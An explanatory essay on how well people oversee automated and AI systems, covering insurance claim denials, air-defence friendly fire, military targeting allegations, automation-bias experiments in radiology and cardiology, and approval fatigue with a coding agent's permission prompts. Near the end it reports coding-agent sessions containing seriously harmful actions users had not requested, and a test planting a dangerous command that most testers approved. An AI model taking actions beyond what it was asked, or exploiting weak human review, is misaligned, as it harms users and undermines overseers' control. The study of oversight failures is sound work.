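Direct observation elsewhere gives some reason to doubt compliance records. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' electronic records. The records showed that staff had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed only 47%. The teams almost always held the sign-in and the time-out, so counting only whether these took place would have made compliance look excellent. *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*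 found that a Canadian teaching hospital based its reports on a separate compliance form, not on the checklist itself.

A rough calculation shows how much box-ticking could explain. Suppose a properly performed checklist cuts deaths by 47%, as in the 2009 study, and a neglected one does nothing. Deaths in Ontario fell by about 8.5%, so the share of operations with a proper checklist would have been

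8.5 ÷ 47 ≈ 0.18

Box-ticking could fully explain the gap between the two studies only if staff neglected the checklist in about four out of five operations. In a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss, staff fully completed it in 39% of operations. At that rate, deaths would have fallen by about 18%, which is just within the range consistent with the Ontario data. So box-ticking might account for the gap, but it is at least as likely that the 2009 study overestimated the benefit.

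The Dutch hospital's results also show how easily researchers can overestimate the effect of completing a checklist. Patients whose checklists were complete were much less likely to die, while those with partial checklists did no better than patients treated before the hospital introduced the checklist. But a team may well skip items because the patient is bleeding heavily and there is no time, and such patients are more likely to die with or without a checklist.

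In 2019 Urbach, Dimick and colleagues debated the evidence in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had worked on the 2009 study, argued that hospitals need time and support to use the checklist properly. They pointed to South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training, but not in the others. They also cited Scotland, which introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that surgical deaths there fell by 36.6%, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery.

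David Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that the hospitals and teams that complete such programmes differ from the rest in ways that also affect survival. The only randomised trial they knew of covered just two hospitals and found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. Both still wanted hospitals to keep using checklists, because checklists improve teamwork.

Both sides could be partly right, but neither supports the claim that following rules makes people complacent. Staff who tick a box without doing the check are not following the rule. They may be bored, rushed or convinced that the check is pointless. Ontario's public reporting also gave hospitals a reason to want the box ticked whether or not anyone did the check, much as Malmstrom's commanders cared about the score.

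### When the rule beats the person

Critics of mechanical rules must also address a large body of research in which the rules outperform professionals. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the predictions of trained professionals with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas nearly always did at least as well. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the professionals were clearly better in only 6% to 16%.

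A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a person may weigh them differently from one day to the next. An inattentive clerk who applies a good rule may therefore make fewer mistakes than an attentive clerk who relies on judgement, so the rule could be worth using even if it makes clerks somewhat less attentive.

Rules can also free attention for other things. A surgical team with a checklist doesn't have to keep track of whether somebody gave the antibiotics, and can think about the patient instead. That could help people as busy as the San Francisco emergency doctors, who thought less about each patient when they had many others. But people don't necessarily use the freed attention to look for exceptions. In the 1993 flight simulation, people used it for their other tasks and missed the software's failures.

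Meehl knew that rules have exceptions. In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema this evening, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. However, people often think they have found such an exception when they have not.

Suppose a rule for yes-or-no decisions is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a clerk overrides it in ten. If the clerk picks those ten at random, the rule would have been right in eight of them, and the number of correct decisions falls to 74. If the clerk is good at spotting exceptions and the rule was wrong in seven of the ten, the number rises to 84. Discretion helps only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases people override.

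### The call screeners in Allegheny County

A computer fault in Pennsylvania let researchers test whether people can pick the right cases. Staff on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20, using records of the family's contact with welfare services, the courts and other agencies. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

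The county later discovered that the tool had been reading some of its inputs wrongly, often as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. Most of the scores shown were the same or close, but some were badly wrong. The researchers examined 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

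The screeners used the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that the correct calculation would have labelled mandatory, up from 58%. But they did not follow it blindly. When it showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher, and only about 30% of the others. After visiting, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range, which suggests the screeners chose well.

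The screeners did less well when scores were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, only slightly less than the 66% of all cases with that label. An unnecessary investigation can be serious for a family. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides, and screeners who were unsure might also have preferred to investigate.

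The study shows that people given a score and a partly binding rule can still use other evidence. It can't show that discretion kept the screeners alert, because it had no comparison group without discretion. The screeners also didn't have to notice that a score was wrong, because they heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. A screener who ignored the score altogether would have caught many of the same cases.

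De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the screeners had learned to judge calls before the tool existed. People who join later may never get that practice, and a lack of practice on the job would then matter more. The data end in December 2017, less than a year and a half after the tool was introduced, so it is too soon to tell whether this happens.

The county introduced a rebuilt version of the tool in late 2018. Attention then shifted from faulty scores to fairness. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that if the county had followed the tool alone, its investigation rates for Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points. The screeners' actual decisions reduced the difference to 9 points. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was looking into concerns that the tool could discriminate against families with disabilities.

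## What is a human sign-off worth when cases arrive too fast?

The Allegheny County screeners could overrule a wrong score because they had heard the call and had time to look up the family's records. Many people who approve a computer's output have only seconds for each case. In that time, even an alert expert who is free to disagree can add very little.

### The arithmetic of review

The time a reviewer can give each case depends on how many cases arrive and how many people are on duty:

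minutes per case = (reviewers × 60) ÷ cases per hour

Suppose software sends 120 recommendations an hour to two reviewers, and a proper review takes five minutes. The reviewers have (2 × 60) ÷ 120 = 1 minute for each recommendation. They can properly review 24 an hour, or one in five. Reviewing all of them properly would take eight more reviewers.

Reviewers may catch fewer errors by spending a minute on every case than by reading a sample properly, even though checking every case sounds more thorough. Suppose that six of 120 recommendations are wrong, that only the full file shows it, and that opening the file and finding the right page takes two minutes. Reviewers who spend a minute on each case will catch none of the six. If they use the same time to read 24 randomly chosen cases properly, they will catch 1.2 on average, and more if they can guess which cases are doubtful. But the organisation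 would then have to admit that nobody had reviewed the other 96, whereas with one-minute checks a person signs off all 120.

Ten reviewers are enough only if recommendations arrive at a steady rate. If 150 arrived in one hour, the reviewers would fall 30 behind and stay behind until a quiet hour. That delay is acceptable for insurance claims, but not for a decision about an aircraft approaching a missile battery.

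The two reviewers have one minute per case however tired they are. They needn't be complacent either, since they may know that a minute isn't enough. A manager can produce the same result by setting each reviewer a quota of 60 cases an hour.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In many American states, a health insurer may not reject a claim on medical grounds until one of its doctors has reviewed it. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum on how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments. Software called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna would cover the procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, called a medical director, for denial. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients'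 files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. For all the doctors together, that comes to

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

At five minutes each, the denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months.

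Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but ProPublica also reported on a company scorecard that credited one medical director with 121,000 denials in the first two months of 2022. Even if the director worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, each denial got about 9.5 seconds on average.

Cost explains the speed better than fatigue does. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that cheap claims had often cost more to review than to pay. Processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the PxDx list. It estimated that this would lead it to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If an ordinary review cost even $200, reviewing those claims would have cost more than denying them saved, so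 the plan made financial sense only if nobody looked at them closely.

Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and it set target times for slower kinds of review. According to a 2024 ProPublica article, company dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues complaining that they couldn't do a good job in four minutes. These targets show that the company measured speed, but they don't show how many decisions were wrong.

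### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quotes a company statement that the review happens only after treatment, so it denies nobody care, and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

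The company also argued that its doctors could work quickly because they relied on policies based on scientific literature. This defence has some merit. If experts wrote a sound policy, they did most of the thinking before any claim arrived, and Meehl's comparisons of formulas with professionals suggest that a second opinion on every claim might not improve the results. In that case, patients would lose little if no doctor signed off on their claims.

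This defence works only if somebody notices when the policy doesn't fit. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision about seven months after the test. Nobody has published how many of the 300,000 denials were mistakes of this kind.

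Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that three of the six patients had no standing to challenge PxDx, because they had not answered Cigna's evidence that it hadn't used the system on their claims. But he allowed a claim for breach of fiduciary duty to proceed, along with part of a claim under California's unfair competition law.

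The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the software. Judge Drozd refused to read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had merely pushed a button, because he was ruling on whether the lawsuit could continue and had to take the patients' account as true.

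The case is still far from a verdict. A third plaintiff with a live claim left it in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a timetable for deciding whether the plaintiffs can represent other patients, with the last brief due in March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

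### A minute to identify an aircraft

Cigna could have let claims wait while it hired more doctors. An air-defence crew can't slow an approaching aircraft, but its commanders can decide in advance how much to leave to the software.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares two American systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track objects by radar and guide missiles to intercept them. Their software can classify each object as friendly, unknown or hostile from its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to identification friend or foe (IFF), an automatic radio query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer.

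Commanders can choose how much the Patriot missile system's software does. In semi-automatic mode, it picks out threats and a person fires. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. If the operator is distracted or undecided, the system will therefore hold fire in semi-automatic mode but launch in automatic mode.

The Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, it misclassified allied aircraft, and three airmen died. In March, its software classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and the Patriot crew fired because they believed they were under attack. In April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

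A British military inquiry into the Tornado's loss concluded that the battery crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had followed their procedures, but their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and hadn't prepared them to identify false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. If they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

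Although a minute is fifty times as long as Cigna's alleged average, the crew had little to check the classification against, and waiting would have seemed dangerous because they thought a missile was heading for them. More time would have helped mainly by letting the software correct itself or letting the crew ask somebody with better information.

### Why the Army trusted its software more than the Navy did

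Kahn and colleagues trace the crews' behaviour to choices the Army had made beforehand. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Critics said its training relied on "rote drills" and neglected judgement. Patriot also had a fine reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, but it was partly undeserved. Congressional auditors later found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of Patriot's engagements.

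In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed its mistake. One researcher quoted in the CSET study called a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff "de facto a fully automated system". The incidents are some of the better evidence that rote training makes people rely too much on software, though the investigators already knew how the engagements had ended.

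The Navy gave people a larger part in the decision. Several trained sailors work together to identify an object, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to send aircraft to look at anything that did not reply. But if time was short, it told them to assume the object was an enemy, so the Navy's more sceptical approach still depended on having time.

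People also made the worst mistake in the comparison. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after take-off, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's Aegis system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. They had expected an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

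We can't tell from the two services' records which approach is safer, because the Army and Navy faced different threats, the accidents happened 15 years apart, and the manual that best illustrates the Navy's caution appeared after the *Vincennes* had fired. Kahn and colleagues do, however, establish that two organisations can use much the same automation but give people very different roles.

### The Gaza allegations

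In April 2024 +972 Magazine published *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system, Lavender, that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

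According to the officers, the army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system right about 90% of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, and checking dozens a day. The main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman's name meant the software had made a mistake. Another officer described constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets.

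The Israeli military denied this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the military's own rules.

The officers' accounts agreed on important points, and *The Guardian* also published them. But outsiders have not been able to inspect the system or the records of its use, so the 20-second figure remains an allegation.

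If the allegation is true, the short check was only part of the problem. Suppose ten of the 100 names on a list are wrong, and one of those ten is a woman's. An officer who checks only the target's sex will remove her and approve the other nine mistakes. The list improves from 90% correct to about 91% (90 of 99). An officer who spent ten minutes on the same question would do no better. To catch the other nine, the officer would need evidence about what each man did and enough time to read it.

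### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that at least 123 of the dead were children, while Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) gives a figure of about 120.

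American forces were using Maven, a targeting system made by the company Palantir. Maven analyses satellite and drone data and intelligence reports to suggest targets. Newsweek reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A commentary, *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), states that it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

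A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each, because many teams may have worked at once and planners may have prepared targets long before the war. If each target needed four hours of checking, the work would take 4,000 hours, or 500 analysts each working one eight-hour shift. Nobody outside can work out how much time each target got without knowing how many analysts there were and when they started.

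Most public information about the cause comes from unnamed officials. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported on an internal Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. According to Erfan's summary, investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI contributed. EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Newsweek describes other press reports, also citing American officials, of ignored warnings.

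Some headlines went much further. According to Erfan's, the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, and the title of a French article, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, names Palantir's AI as the cause. In their text, both articles list the software as one of several contributing causes.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek, so the role of AI in the strike remains unsettled.

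Even if a person made the final decision, we would still know little about how good the check was. If the reviewer saw only an old image from before the building was a school, or one that did not show its use, an hour of careful study might have led to the same approval as a rushed minute. The findings could show whether something like this happened.

### Time, refusal and feedback

| Case | Time for each decision | What set the pace | How a mistake would come to light |
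|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | 1.2 seconds on average, which Cigna disputes | The cost of review, and perhaps the scorecards | A patient's appeal |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About a minute | An approaching aircraft | The loss of an allied aircraft |
| Aegis and Flight 655 | A few minutes | An approaching aircraft, during a battle | The loss of an airliner |
| Gaza, as alleged | About 20 seconds | Demand for more targets | Intelligence gathered after a strike, if anyone looked |
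| Minab | Not public | Not public | Press reports and an unpublished inquiry |

Only the two air-defence crews had a deadline that their own side could not change. Cigna could have hired more doctors or paid more claims without review, and the Israeli military, if the officers' account is right, could have approved fewer targets a day. In such cases the organisation decides how little time reviewers have, so it makes little sense to blame their stamina.

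A reviewer needs to be able to refuse, as well as enough time. A Patriot crew in semi-automatic mode could refuse by not firing, but they believed that refusing might kill them. Cigna's directors faced a much smaller penalty, but they faced it all day. If a batch of 50 denials took ten seconds, a doctor who spent five minutes on one of them would take 310 seconds over the batch, 31 times as long, and the difference would appear on the monthly scorecard. The Gaza officers' accounts don't make clear what happened to someone who turned down many targets, and no public evidence shows who could have stopped the strike on Minab.

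Feedback was poor almost everywhere. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx denial. If people with good and bad claims were equally likely to appeal, a doctor who wrongly denied 100 claims would prompt about five appeals, and a colleague might handle those, as happened with van Terheyden's. The doctor could believe for years that the denials were sound. The Patriot crews could hardly have missed their mistakes, but a crew fires so rarely that it can't learn from experience which classifications to doubt. They had to learn from other people's mistakes and from training, which in 2003 had not covered false alarms.

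## How well do people catch the mistakes of AI systems?

Cigna's doctors and the Patriot crews had too little time or information to check the computer's output properly, so their records don't show how well people can do it. In an experiment, researchers can give people enough time and information, plant mistakes in the output and count the ones they miss.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms for *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

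| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. These percentages compare images with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how well the same radiologists would have done without suggestions.

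In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The error rate strongly affects the overall result. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% of all ratings right (0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8). If only 2% were wrong and they responded in the same way, they would get about 78% right, although the few patients with a wrong suggestion would be just as badly off.

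Experience protected people better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI. The study had too few readers to overturn the mammogram experiment, but it suggests that experts sometimes resist false alarms.

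People may find it harder to disregard an AI when its mistake is failing to flag something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a University of Nottingham study published in July 2026. Ten mammogram readers examined 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, which had missed the cancer in 14 of them. On those 14, the typical reader found 71% of the cancers alone and 39% with the AI. This is stronger evidence than the 2023 experiment because the same people had also read the same cases without help.

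False alarms had the opposite effect. In healthy cases that the AI marked as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. Perhaps they had become more reluctant to flag anything in the second round. The tool also gave each suspicious area a score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured them. In one healthy woman's case, six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area when working alone, but only two did so when the AI showed them prompts with scores between 10 and 35.

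Cameras tracked where the readers looked. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on points in the image 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. This fall of about 6% seems too small to explain why they found nearly half as many cancers with the AI. The readers probably kept looking, but they seem to have judged what they saw differently.

An AI can do more good than harm even if people miss many of its mistakes. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening found 5.0. The AI also cut the reading workload by 44%.

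### Doctors with a failing AI

An AI system that has worked well may start to fail because of a software fault or a change in the data it receives. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice such a failure. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced doctors.

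The participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but had actually written the advice themselves. The advice was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. The researchers also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken.

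The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. When the researchers asked about the experiment afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When they asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

Was the decline hard to detect? If a doctor is right with probability a and the AI with probability r, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree with probability

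a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

For a doctor who is right 80% of the time, this gives the following numbers.

| AI's accuracy | Wrong suggestions in ten | Expected disagreements in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 5 | 5.0 |
| 0% | 10 | 8.0 |

The doctor sees only the disagreements, and nothing in the sequence of each trial revealed who was right. On any single case it is sensible to defer to a system that is supposed to be 96% accurate. When it disagrees with this doctor, the chance that the AI is right is

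(0.96 × 0.2) ÷ (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) ≈ 0.86

But the accumulating disagreements should have raised doubts. A 96% accurate AI would disagree with this doctor on about two cases in a block of ten, and on eight or more in only about one block in 5,000. The participants seem to have treated each disagreement separately or blamed themselves. Their confidence in their own answers fell before their trust in the AI did.

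Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to protect them, but in the last block, where all the advice was wrong, this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be chance, but there was no sign that answering first helped. These participants' first answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, but every time they changed one to match the advice in the last block, they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

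Tiredness is also an unlikely explanation. If people had grown too tired to hear the murmurs, their first, unaided answers would have become less accurate too, but the accuracy of those answers stayed steady.

Schlicker and colleagues note several limits of their study. Over a third of the participants were still students, although experience made no difference to the results. They worked in a quiet room on one small task, without a patient to examine or any other clinical information. The blocks always came in the same order, which may have affected the results. The researchers also can't separate the effect of the useless advice in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. A real malfunction might be subtler or come and go, and a busy clinic would probably make it harder to spot.

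Individual doctors also have difficulty judging a system from the patients they see. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. A check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

### Approving an agent's actions

Programmers who use AI agents get far more requests than these doctors did, and most of the requests are dull. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

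A high approval rate, like a high override rate, doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task, so they are evidently willing to refuse an agent, at least when it asks about something they have an opinion on. A plan describes the work in ordinary language and may simply not be what the programmer wanted, whereas they may have no view about a prompt to approve one command out of dozens.

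Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the approval prompts or told the software not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

### The planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to find out how many dangerous commands people would stop. The testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it could do no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

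Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue may explain only part of this decline, because each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Suppose that 30% of testers read carefully and stop half of the dangerous commands, while the rest click quickly and stop 3%. Together they would stop about 17%. If the careful testers work slowly and make up only 4% of those who reach 50 prompts, testers at that stage would stop about 5%, even though nobody's attention had changed. Such a large change in the mix of testers seems unlikely to explain the whole decline, but it could easily explain part of it.

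If individuals did become less attentive, we can't tell from the figures whether they were tired, had got used to the prompts, or reasonably expected the next one to be harmless too. The Swedish triage nurses handled a different problem on each call and showed little sign of a decline over a whole shift, which is some reason to suspect repetition more than tiredness here.

The decline in refusals accounts for few of the missed commands. If testers had refused dangerous commands as often throughout as they did early on, they would have stopped about 179 of the 1,053, about 36 more than they did, and about 874 would still have got through. Most testers missed the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts.

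The test setting may have caused part of that problem. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and people who know an environment is artificial may reasonably approve a command that would alarm them at work. But people usually take more care when they know they are being watched, so real users could do worse.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a low score, because it published the result to explain why an automated check would replace most of the prompts. The finding is worth taking seriously because the sample is large and the outcome is simple to count, but an independent team should repeat it with programmers working on their own projects.

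People sometimes miss harmful actions in real work. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, according to an AI grader. This figure is not enough to calculate a catch rate, because it doesn't show how many harmful actions users refused.

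### Checking code but not commands

Independent studies of programmers in 2026 rely mostly on self-reports. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that, of the practitioners who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. About three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

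Developers who carefully review the code that AI agents write are not necessarily careful when approving the agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67% of the others, which is not a clear difference. These figures probably overstate carelessness, because a developer may reasonably approve internet searches without close review and still study requests to read passwords.

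Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This does not mean that awareness makes people careless, since developers who approve more may run into more problems. However, the gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

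Faulty code can be hard to catch in review because it can look finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any sign of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same experiment. People were confident while missing the hidden faults, because they ran generic checks and did not look for evidence that would expose a particular mistake. For example, a programmer may run a date-sorting function, see a tidy list and move on, when only a leap-year date would have shown the fault.

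Intending to check an AI system's work carefully may not help people catch many more of its mistakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an eye-tracking study in which developers looked for longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

### Hard advice and routine requests

Doctors and programmers seem to miss mistakes for different reasons. The doctors found the question hard, and the AI offered an answer from a source they had been told was excellent. Many listened to the heart sound, reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Telling them to pay more attention would probably not have helped, because they had no way to find out whether they or the AI was right. A programmer who approves the fiftieth command may never have formed an opinion about it. If the command is clearly dangerous, reading it might be enough to catch the mistake.

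Approval works better when requests are few, easy to understand and often should be refused. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or refuse every action of an AI assistant over a simulated day. Eleven of the 18 actions were necessary for the tasks the participants had set. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants allowed 94% of the necessary actions and blocked about 60% of the others, spending roughly eight seconds on each decision.

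Some of the actions they allowed may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked 68%.

| What people reviewed | How often it was wrong | Mistakes people avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram ratings, very experienced radiologists | 12 in 40 | 45.5% |
| Heart sounds, last block | 10 in 10 | 58% |
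| A simulated assistant's errands | 7 in 18 | 60% |
| A coding agent's commands | One planted in each session | 13.6% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the people, tasks and stakes differed, and guessing would give 50% on the heart sounds. But the lowest figure comes from the task in which mistakes were rarest, and in ordinary use most AI systems make mistakes far less often than the ones in these experiments. People may therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes in everyday work than the higher figures suggest.

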